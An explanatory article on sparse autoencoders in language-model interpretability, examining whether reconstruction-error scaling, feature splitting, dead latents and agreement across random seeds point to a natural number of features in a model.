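# Whether the scaling of sparse dictionaries implies a natural number of features in a language model

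## Sparse dictionaries and what a natural number of features would mean

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions from which a researcher can reconstruct a neural network's internal activity, using only a few directions at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, train these dictionaries on language models in the hope of listing what a model represents. They have to choose the number of directions before training, and they have tried sizes from a few hundred to tens of millions. They disagree about whether one of these sizes is right because the model contains that many features, or whether the number is only a setting of the method.

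### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. In OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, the list has 768 numbers, so each activation is a vector in a 768-dimensional space.

Single entries are a poor guide to what the list represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small model in which one neuron, or one entry of the list, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look at directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries. A property such as "this text is in French" may correspond to how far the activation extends along one direction. *Toy Models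 of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes this assumption as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths f₁, f₂, …, the activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i.

A feature here is a property that the language model itself represents, but this does not settle which properties count. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, which they admitted is slightly circular. If any function of the input is a feature, there is no limit to the number of features, since "cat" and "car" can be combined into "cat plus car", which they regard as a mixture and not a feature in its own right. Whether a better definition would make features countable is disputed.

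A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which a feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of the features whose directions overlap with its own.

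The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), share a single dimension. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, so a positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present. If each feature is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, the failure occurs on one token in ten thousand. Sharing dimensions causes few errors when features are rare, which is why interpreters expect more directions than dimensions and expect few of those directions to be in use on any one token.

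### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. It consists of an encoder, which computes how strongly each unit is active, and a decoder, which adds up the corresponding directions. In lightly simplified notation, the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline is

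z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, with d entries, and x̂ is its reconstruction. The list z has n entries, one for each unit. E is an n-by-d table of encoder weights, D is a d-by-n table whose columns are the n directions, and b and c are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c, but not n.

Each unit, with its row of E and its column of D, is called a latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reserve this word for what the SAE has learned, as distinct from a feature of the data. The distinction matters because many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, call the learned units "features", which makes it easy to assume that counting latents also counts the features of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory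 of deep learning, more cautiously calls the columns of the decoder "candidate feature directions".

The total number of latents, n, is the dictionary size, or width. The number active on one token is the sparsity level, L0 or k. If nothing kept k small, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could copy its input, and we would learn nothing from it. There are two common ways to keep k small.

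- The L1 method adds a penalty to the training objective, which becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁: the squared error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activity. A larger λ gives fewer active latents, but the researcher learns how many only by measuring the average L0 afterwards. The penalty also pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that ought to be strong. And an SAE could dodge it by lengthening the columns of D and shrinking z to match, so Bricken and colleagues hold every column at length one.
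- The TopK method drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest entries of z on each token and sets the rest to zero, so that k is exact and the researcher chooses it in advance, like n.

Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between x and x̂. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation, to make it comparable across models. A value of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 is no better than predicting the mean.

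Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations has four latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and that the offsets and the mean activation are zero. With one active latent, the best reconstruction of the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which uses latent 1 at strength 3. The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared length is 10, so the error on this activation is 0.1. With two active latents, latent 1 at strength 3 and latent 2 at strength 1 reconstruct the activation exactly.

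The encoder still has to find that combination. If it only measured how far (3, 1) extends along each of the four directions, it would get 3, 1, 2.6 and −1.8, and TopK with k = 2 would keep latents 1 and 3. Their sum is (4.56, 2.08), and its error of 0.36 is worse than that of latent 1 alone. The 2.6 is interference, because latent 3 overlaps with latents 1 and 2. Training the encoder's weights separately from the decoder's makes it possible to correct such errors.

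Latent 3 at strength 5 exactly rebuilds the activation (3, 4), as does the sum of latent 1 at strength 3 and latent 2 at strength 4. A dictionary that contains latent 3 needs one active latent here, and a smaller dictionary without it needs two. The activation alone doesn't determine whether the model represents a single property along (0.6, 0.8) or two properties that happen to be present together.

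This ambiguity makes n hard to choose. In *Circuits Updates* (2023), a note on early experiments, interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic ask how anyone could know that they had picked enough latents to "get all the features" without splitting a true feature into many parts. Singling out one size as special requires some criterion other than low reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 reconstructs every activation perfectly by having a latent for every direction, but has no structure.

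"A natural number of features" could mean a dictionary size at which the error curve has a knee, a size beyond which the latents stop changing, or a size that gives the shortest description of the activations. A layer could have any one of these without the others.

### A knee in the error curve

Suppose a researcher trains increasingly large dictionaries on the same activations, with the same k, and plots reconstruction error against dictionary size n. A knee is a size at which the slope of that curve changes abruptly.

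An idealised example shows why a knee in the error curve would be informative. Suppose a layer has exactly 100 features, equally common and equally strong, with directions at right angles, and one is present on each token. With k = 1, the best dictionary of n latents leaves an error of 1 − n/100 for n up to 100, measured as a fraction of the error from guessing zero. The error falls in a straight line to zero at n = 100 and stays there, so the position of the knee gives the number of features.

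In a real layer, the corner may be too faint to see if some features are thousands of times rarer than others, because the rarest contribute almost nothing to the error. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence against a definite number of features than a sharp corner would be for one. The formulas that researchers fit to such data allow the curve to flatten gradually, but gradual flattening is not a knee in this sense.

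A knee could also come from poor training. Some latents, called dead latents, stop activating during training and never recover, and a large dictionary full of them is in effect a small one. A knee would be convincing only if it appeared in dictionaries with few dead latents, trained until the error stopped improving. It should also stay at about the same n when k changes, since the number of features in a layer does not depend on how many latents a researcher allows to be active.

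### A set of latents that stops changing

A natural number of features could also be visible in the latents. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary size were unlimited, and that smaller dictionaries represent roughly the same content with less specific latents. If so, once n is large enough for the whole set, increasing it further should add no new features. The old latents should reappear, and the extra ones should stay dead or duplicate them. Feature splitting, the replacement of one latent by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, should stop.

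The same latents should also recur when a researcher repeats the training from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, observe that the hope of enumerating a model's features seems to presuppose "a unique, objective decomposition". To test this, they train SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random seed. Because the order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, they pair each latent of one SAE with a single latent of the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They do this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights, and count a latent as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Gerasimov, Rusalev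 and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead give each latent a graded score, the probability that a similar latent appears in an independently trained SAE.

Recurrence at one dictionary size is not enough to establish a natural number of features. Every run with 1,000 latents might agree with every other, and so might every run with 10,000, while the two sets differed throughout. That would show that the method is reliable at each size, but not how many features there are. The latents would have to agree across both seeds and sizes, from some n upward. Leask and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call canonical units. These must be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). Latents might recur in every run and still be compounds, as latent 3 in the two-dimensional example would be if the model really represented two properties.

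Agreement between separately trained language models is a more demanding test than agreement between SAEs trained on one model. Bricken and colleagues treat it as evidence that the features are real, or at least reproducible. They grant that the dictionary method itself could produce the agreement, since a bias in the method would recur across models just as reliably as a real feature.

### A shortest description

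Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare SAEs by description length, the total number of bits it would take to send a set of activations to someone who accepts some fixed error. The sender transmits the decoder once, then for each activation a list of which latents are active and how strongly. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while staying within the permitted error.

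The part of the message that the sender repeats for every token takes at most about k(B + log₂ n) bits, where k is the number of active latents, n is the dictionary size, B is the number of bits used to encode each active latent's strength, and log₂ n is the number needed to identify it. If B = 7, n = 1,024 and k = 32, the limit is 32 × (7 + 10) = 544 bits per token. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so the larger dictionary uses fewer bits only if it reaches the same error with 30 or fewer active latents. Increasing n shortens the message as long as it reduces k enough, and the size at which it stops doing so is a candidate for the natural number of features.

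A minimum is little evidence that the layer contains separate features, because when one term rises with n and another falls, their sum will usually be lowest somewhere either way. Anthropic proposed a more specific test. They plot "total information", which is likewise the information in the dictionary plus the information in the codes, against reconstruction error for dictionaries of many sizes. They then look for a "bounce", a turn in the plot at one particular size, and write that finding bounces in real data would seem to be significant evidence of "real features". That size should also stay roughly the same under reasonable changes in B and in the permitted error, since the researcher chooses both and neither is a property of the model.

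The dictionary size that gives the shortest description can also depend on the amount of data. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the total number of bits needed for the codes grows with the number of activations, while the number needed for the decoder does not. A larger dictionary may therefore lengthen the total description for a million tokens but shorten it for a billion, even though the language model is the same.

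### One layer and one dataset, or the whole model

Whichever meaning one adopts, an SAE of the kind described here gives a number for only one place in the network and one collection of text. Gao and colleagues take activations from a single layer of each model, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Their counts will leave out any property that the model has finished using before that layer. Summing the counts across layers would include a property that persists through ten layers ten times.

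The training text matters just as much. A corpus with no organic chemistry gives an SAE no training signal for organic chemistry latents, however much the model has learned about the subject. If two features always occur on the same tokens in a constant ratio, only their sum appears in the activations, and one latent is enough to represent both. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that a model has some true number M of basic units and lists three obstacles to finding them: M is unknown and probably very large, the particular training data shape the dictionary, and it is unclear how anyone could tell that a learned dictionary had recovered the true units. A plateau at 50,000 latents on one corpus could therefore be a property of the corpus rather than the model. A natural number of features for the model would have to stay stable when the researcher changes the text, and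 counting them would require a rule for deciding when latents in two different layers represent the same feature.

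## How reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows

Researchers have measured reconstruction error for dictionaries of a few thousand latents up to about 16 million. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but the improvement is slow, and the researchers describe it with smooth formulas that have no knee. Most of these formulas have the form

L = A·n^(−p) + B

where L is the error and n is the dictionary size. B is the floor, a constant that the error approaches as n grows. The first term is the reducible part of the error. It follows a power law, and p is the width exponent. Doubling n multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−p), whatever n was to begin with. With p = 1, each doubling would halve it. With p = 0.16, which is close to the value for GPT-4, each doubling removes only about a tenth.

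### Spending a fixed amount of compute

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied how best to use limited computation to train an SAE. They took activations from after the third layer of a small four-layer language model. The computation needed for training grows with the product of the number of latents and the number of training steps, so a fixed amount allows either a large dictionary with little training or a smaller one with more. The researchers varied both numbers and held settings such as the learning rate fixed. For each compute budget, they recorded the lowest loss and the combination that reached it, a procedure known as compute-optimal training.

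The researchers' loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, so it mixes reconstruction with sparsity. Other weightings gave similar trends, although losses with different weightings can't be compared. The researchers recommend extrapolating from small runs to plan expensive ones. They expect the details to depend on the model, the layer and the training method, and they warn that a lower loss does not reliably mean more useful latents.

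In the same update, Anthropic describes an improved training method. With this method, the loss kept falling as dictionaries grew to several million latents, for language models of various sizes. With its 2023 method, large dictionaries often had a higher loss, many dead latents, or many nearly identical latents. Such training faults could easily produce a false knee.

The update also warns about curves that mix error and penalty, because two dictionaries can have almost the same loss while using very different numbers of latents per token. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%. A curve of error against n is easier to interpret if k stays fixed, as the TopK method allows.

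### Training until the error stops falling

Gao and colleagues measured GPT-4 dictionaries in two ways. They began with compute-optimal training, as Anthropic had, and fitted the formula

L = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. The dictionaries along this curve range from roughly 10,000 to 10 million latents, and only the smallest lie off the trend. An exponent of 0.084 means that halving the reducible part takes about 3,800 times more compute.

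"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" calls it "arguably unprincipled" to train SAEs for the lowest reconstruction error a compute budget allows. The approach makes sense for language models, which are trained for their predictions, but SAEs are trained for their latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A larger dictionary also offers more latents to choose from on each token, which makes a low error easier to reach. Compute-optimal curves are hard to use for counting features because dictionary size and amount of training both change along them, so a change in slope could come from either.

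Gao and colleagues therefore also trained dictionaries to convergence, or until the error practically stopped improving, to show the best reconstruction their method can reach at each size. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small. By the GPT-4 rule, a dictionary 128 times larger needs about 23 times as many tokens. Since k stays the same, the average latent is then active less than a fifth as many times during training. Gao and colleagues note that the rule must fail eventually, because the amount of data each latent learns from would approach zero.

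They also had to keep latents from dying, since up to 90% died in their tests without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and added a term to the training objective that makes dead latents reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

The convergence series is therefore better suited than a compute-optimal curve to revealing a knee. The error flattened as n grew, and a power law with a floor fitted it substantially better than one without. This surprised Gao and colleagues, because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly.

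### One formula for dictionary size and sparsity

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues combined the effects of dictionary size and sparsity in one formula:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k)

The six fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For any fixed k, this reduces to A·n^(−p) + B, with

- A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k)
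- p = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k
- B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

With k = 32 active latents, ln k is 3.466, so the width exponent p is 0.017 + 0.146 = 0.163, A is 1.49 and the floor B is 0.199. For a dictionary of n = 131,072 latents, n^(−0.163) is about 0.147, so the reducible part of the error is 1.49 × 0.147 = 0.22 and the total error is 0.42. The table repeats the calculation for other values of n and k.

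| Active latents (k) | Width exponent | Floor | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 1.05 million (extrapolated) | Error at 16.8 million (extrapolated) | Growth in n that halves the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 23 times |

Only the errors at 131,072 latents are close to the data. Gao and colleagues' plot of their joint fit has marks at 10,000 and 100,000 latents and ends before a million. The figures for 1.05 million latents therefore extrapolate by up to a factor of ten, and those for 16.8 million by more than a hundred. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of about 16.8 million latents, but they ran out of compute before it converged and could not include it in a consistent series. The error of 0.30 is therefore the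 formula's prediction for a fully trained dictionary of 16.8 million latents.

The last column is sensitive to rounding. The published constants have only two or three digits, so the 71 could be anything from about 67 to 75. Training a dictionary 71 times larger takes more than 1,000 times the compute, because by the n^0.65 rule it needs about 16 times as many tokens, and each token takes about 71 times as much compute to process.

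The table also shows that the curve is steeper when more latents are active, because γ is negative. The steepness therefore depends on how many active latents the researcher chooses, as well as on the layer. Gao and colleagues also found a steeper curve for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with an L1 penalty when both had 128 active latents.

The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the trends began to break down at k = 256 and had clearly broken down at k = 512. At k = 512, the error depended much less on dictionary size, and the SAEs had learned many latents that were active on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues compare learning such latents to learning the k directions that account for most of the variance.

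### What the remaining error costs the language model

It is hard to tell from an error of 0.3 how much of a layer the dictionary has missed. One way to find out is to replace the activations with their reconstructions while the language model runs and see how much worse it predicts the next token.

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. A common score compares the resulting damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. By this measure, the dictionary avoided 98.2% of the damage, but zeroing the activations ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores highly. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much pretraining compute a language model would need to predict as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, which was 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

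A dictionary of 16 million latents therefore misses or misrepresents a good deal of what GPT-4 uses. This is compatible with GPT-4 having many more features, but we can't tell from the figure whether the SAE is missing features or representing the ones it has inaccurately. When k was fixed and only n varied, the damage to the model's predictions also followed a power law in the reconstruction error, with no dictionary size at which the predictions suddenly recovered.

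Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with k = 32 on language models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture. The larger the model, the more latents a dictionary needed to reach a given error, and the smaller the width exponent. One would expect this if larger models represent more features. However, larger models usually also have longer activation vectors, so k = 32 is a tighter restriction for them.

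Figures for Anthropic's four-layer model show the same pattern. A dictionary of 131,072 latents, with an average of 33 active, had a normalised error of 0.16. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.42 at the same size and k = 32. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different types of SAE and scaled the activations differently.

### Exponents from other data

For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues report a width exponent of about 0.26, so the reducible part of the error halves when the dictionary grows 14-fold. They also trained SAEs on random Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. The noise contains no features, yet the error still fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.04. At that rate, halving the error would take a dictionary 33 million times larger. A power law alone is therefore not evidence of features. The much faster fall in error for real activations is better evidence.

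In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured exponents for a different kind of data: embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text, typically for use in search. They used an OpenAI model to embed the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers, and trained TopK SAEs on each collection separately. The error followed a power law without a floor, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.18 that rose with k. The exponents were slightly higher for the computer science abstracts.

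These values overlap with those for GPT-4, and the exponent rises with k in both. However, the dictionaries cover a narrow range of sizes, from about 3,000 to 14,000 latents, or two to nine times the 1,536 dimensions of an embedding. With an exponent of 0.15, the error falls by a fifth over that range. A curve that flattened gradually, or one with a knee at 50,000 latents, would look much the same over those sizes. O'Neill and colleagues also trained every SAE for about the same number of steps, not to convergence.

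### Exponents across the layers of Gemma 2

The GPT-4 formula describes a single layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (*The Geometric Wall*, 2026) estimated the width exponent at all 68 layers of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). They used 844 existing SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. A latent in these SAEs counts as active when its value exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies between tokens. To compare dictionaries fairly, they interpolated between SAEs with different average sparsity and estimated the error of each dictionary size at the same k, usually 50.

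The exponent varies with depth. It starts high at the input, falls in the middle layers, peaks about five sixths of the way through the model and is low again in the final layers. Among three layers of the 2B model that Zaher and colleagues examined more closely, it ranges from 0.23 to 0.12. At 0.23 the dictionary has to grow 20-fold to halve the error, and at 0.12 more than 300-fold. A single exponent for a whole model would therefore be misleading, as would a forecast for one layer based on another.

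Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the cloud of points that a layer's activations form. To measure the cloud's curvature, they fit one flat surface to a point's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then compare how much of the neighbours' variation lies outside each surface. If the cloud is curved, a flat surface fits the wider neighbourhood less well. This measure alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the exponent between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. It also predicts the exponents of layers left out of the fit better than formulas based on depth do. If they are right, a low exponent need not mean that a layer has more features, although they think curvature acts mainly through the floor.

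At most layers, the collection has only two dictionary sizes that Zaher and colleagues could use: roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model, and 16,000 and 128,000 in the 9B model. For 62 of the 68 layers, the data therefore give only an average rate of improvement between two sizes. They can't show whether the curve has a knee, either between those sizes or beyond them. The other six layers have three to seven usable sizes.

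Zaher and colleagues had so few sizes that they had to leave the floor out of the formula for most layers. This lowers the exponent, because the total error falls by a smaller proportion than its reducible part. In the GPT-4 formula at k = 32, for example, the total error falls from 0.42 to 0.36 between 131,072 and 1.05 million latents. A power law without a floor would need an exponent of only 0.08 to match that, half the 0.163 for the reducible part. In the three layers of the 2B model where Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor, the exponent rose from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40.

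This complicates one of their comparisons, because exponents from different papers are comparable only if the formulas behind them all include a floor or all omit it. Five sixths of the way through the Gemma models, their exponents at k = 50 are within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value of 0.181 at the same relative depth, but their formula has no floor and the GPT-4 one does. The exponents of 0.38 to 0.40, which do allow for a floor, are about twice the GPT-4 value, though they come from different layers. With an exponent of 0.39, the reducible part of the error halves when the dictionary grows sixfold. With an exponent of 0.181, the dictionary has to grow 46-fold.

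Training budgets also add uncertainty because they grew more slowly than dictionary size. Gemma Scope's dictionaries of up to 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those from 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. Using the n^0.65 rule for GPT-4, Zaher and colleagues estimate that the largest would have needed about 60 billion. In the 9B model, the wider dictionary of each pair is eight times as large as the narrower one but was trained on only twice as many tokens, rather than the nearly four times needed under the rule. Undertraining the wider dictionary makes the curve look flatter than it would at convergence.

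In the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider dictionary has the higher error at k = 50. This must be a result of imperfect training rather than of the layer having few features, because a dictionary of 128,000 latents could reproduce one of 16,000 and leave its other latents unused. Zaher and colleagues exclude such points when they fit curves with a floor. Most of the points they exclude at the six layers are at the two largest sizes, about 524,000 and a million latents. Excluding them is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence about the curve's shape at the sizes where a knee might still appear.

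### Why a power law has no characteristic size

Suppose the error fell exponentially with the number of latents n, as L = e^(−n/N), with N = 50,000. It would drop to 37% of its starting value at 50,000 latents, to 14% at 100,000 and to less than 1% at 250,000. N would be a characteristic size that sets the scale of the curve, and a researcher could read it off the graph.

If reconstruction error L follows a pure power law in the number of latents n, L = A·n^(−p), no dictionary size is special. Going from 1,000 latents to 2,000 removes the same fraction of the error as going from 1 million to 2 million. Counting latents in thousands instead of ones changes A but not the shape of the curve. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, with no bend to mark a particular size.

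A layer whose error follows a power law could still have a definite number of features. That number could be much larger than the largest dictionary tested, and researchers could not infer it from the part of the curve they have measured.

Zaher and colleagues did fit one formula with a built-in transition. In it, part of the error fades away as the dictionary passes a particular size, n*:

L = A·n^(−p) + B/(1 + (n/n*)^δ)

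They compared this formula and two others with a power law plus a constant floor at the six layers that have three or more dictionary sizes. Their criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, favoured the constant floor at five of the six layers. This is some evidence against a transition in those layers, but the test is weak because some of the layers have only three sizes, which is too few to locate a transition.

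A power law with a floor singles out one dictionary size, where the reducible part of the error equals the floor. In the GPT-4 formula at k = 32, this happens at about 240,000 latents, and beyond that most of the error is floor. This crossing point is a poor estimate of the number of features, because it moves to about 130,000 latents at k = 64 and 80,000 at k = 128, whereas the number of features in the layer would stay the same. The error curve also has no sharp turn there. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total error changes only gradually, from about −0.10 at 10,000 latents to −0.06 at 10 million.

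## How the latents change as the dictionary grows

The error curves measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but they don't show what the added latents respond to. To find out, researchers compare latents between dictionaries of different sizes and between dictionaries of the same size trained from different random starting points.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. In the larger dictionaries, feature splitting produced clusters of latents for the same subject, with similar directions.

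One of their examples is a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In the dictionary of 512 latents, it raises the probability of nouns that could follow in almost any mathematical text, such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The dictionary of 16,384 latents has narrower versions. One is active in texts on machine learning and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Another does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup" in abstract algebra and topology, and a third for "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" in gravitation and field theory. The narrower latents therefore differ both in which texts activate them and in how they affect the model's predictions.

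A second example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary of 512 latents has one latent for base64, which is active on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 latents has three. One is active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction helps prediction because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. Bricken and colleagues could not explain the third latent until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 latents has many more for base64.

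Bricken and colleagues traced such splits by comparing when latents in different dictionaries were active and linking the pairs whose activity was similar enough. The links do not form a tree, because latents can both split and merge as the dictionary grows. We therefore can't count a model's features by following each branch to its end.

The same thing happens in much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two and the largest has eleven.

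Some of the added latents do not seem to be finer versions of latents in the smaller dictionary. For example, the two larger dictionaries contain a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco latents, but the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary are unrelated to earthquakes. Leask and colleagues later developed a way to distinguish new latents from finer versions of existing ones by moving latents between dictionaries.

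### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues also checked which concepts have their own latent. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and a human judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. The standard was fairly generous. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists would fail, but one for such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would just pass.

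"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every category, frequent concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, which are those that activate at least once in a large sample of text.

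| Total latents | Dead | Alive | Frequency that gives an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | slightly below 1 in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | slightly below 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably have a latent in only the largest of the three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, about 85 times as many as their largest has.

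The curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincide when each concept's frequency is multiplied by the dictionary's number of living latents. The chance that a concept has a latent therefore depends on its frequency relative to the dictionary's size, and none of the three sizes stands out. The paper suggests a connection with Zipf's law, by which the millionth most common item is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. Under that law, a dictionary with ten times as many living latents reaches about ten times as far down the list of concepts ranked by frequency, and the three dictionaries show no sign that the list ends.

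The largest dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found. However, a combination of other latents may still represent a concept that lacks its own. They point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The missing boroughs could be represented in the same way.

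The frequencies are also approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted words in a stand-in for the training data, and their count for the element lead includes the verb "to lead". They also trained the dictionaries on text much like the model's training data, so they could not tell whether the threshold depends on frequency in the dictionary's training data or in the model's. If it depends on the dictionary's, the threshold reflects the method more than the model.

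### Dead latents

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this standard, about 22 million of the 34 million latents in their largest dictionary were dead. One might conclude that the layer has about 12 million features and that the dead latents had nothing to represent.

The dictionary of 4 million latents, trained on the same layer, is evidence that latents can die even when there are features left to represent. About 1.5 million of its latents were dead and 2.7 million were alive, yet the largest dictionary had almost 12 million living latents. The largest dictionary also had 22 million dead latents, even though two fifths of the London boroughs had no latent in it.

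Latents die because of the way SAEs learn. A latent that is inactive on every token has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no signal to revive it. It can stay dead even if the activations contain structure it could represent. In Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, 7% of latents were dead by the same 10-million-token standard, which left about 15.6 million alive, more than in the Claude dictionary of twice the size. The two teams studied different models, which could explain part of the gap, but up to 90% of latents can die without countermeasures, so the number left alive depends heavily on the training method.

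Counting a latent as dead if it stays inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens can also misclassify rare latents. A latent that activates at random on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of staying inactive throughout the sample. For one token in 100 million, the chance is 90%. Some latents counted as dead in a very large dictionary may therefore represent very rare concepts.

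The number of living latents is also an unreliable count of features, because many of them can detect nearly the same thing. In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes an SAE that he trained on another one-layer model. None of its latents were dead, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these had the same encoder direction. A single input activated 95% of them. Nanda found the same direction with other random seeds but could not interpret it.

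### Agreement between random seeds

Paulo and Belrose compared TopK SAEs trained with different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They counted a latent as shared only if it matched in both the encoder and the decoder. By that standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared only 42% of their latents. For Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

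Some of the latents without a counterpart, called orphans, are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. But on average, latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better explanations.

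Earlier work had found more agreement across random seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that previous studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. They confirmed that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do.

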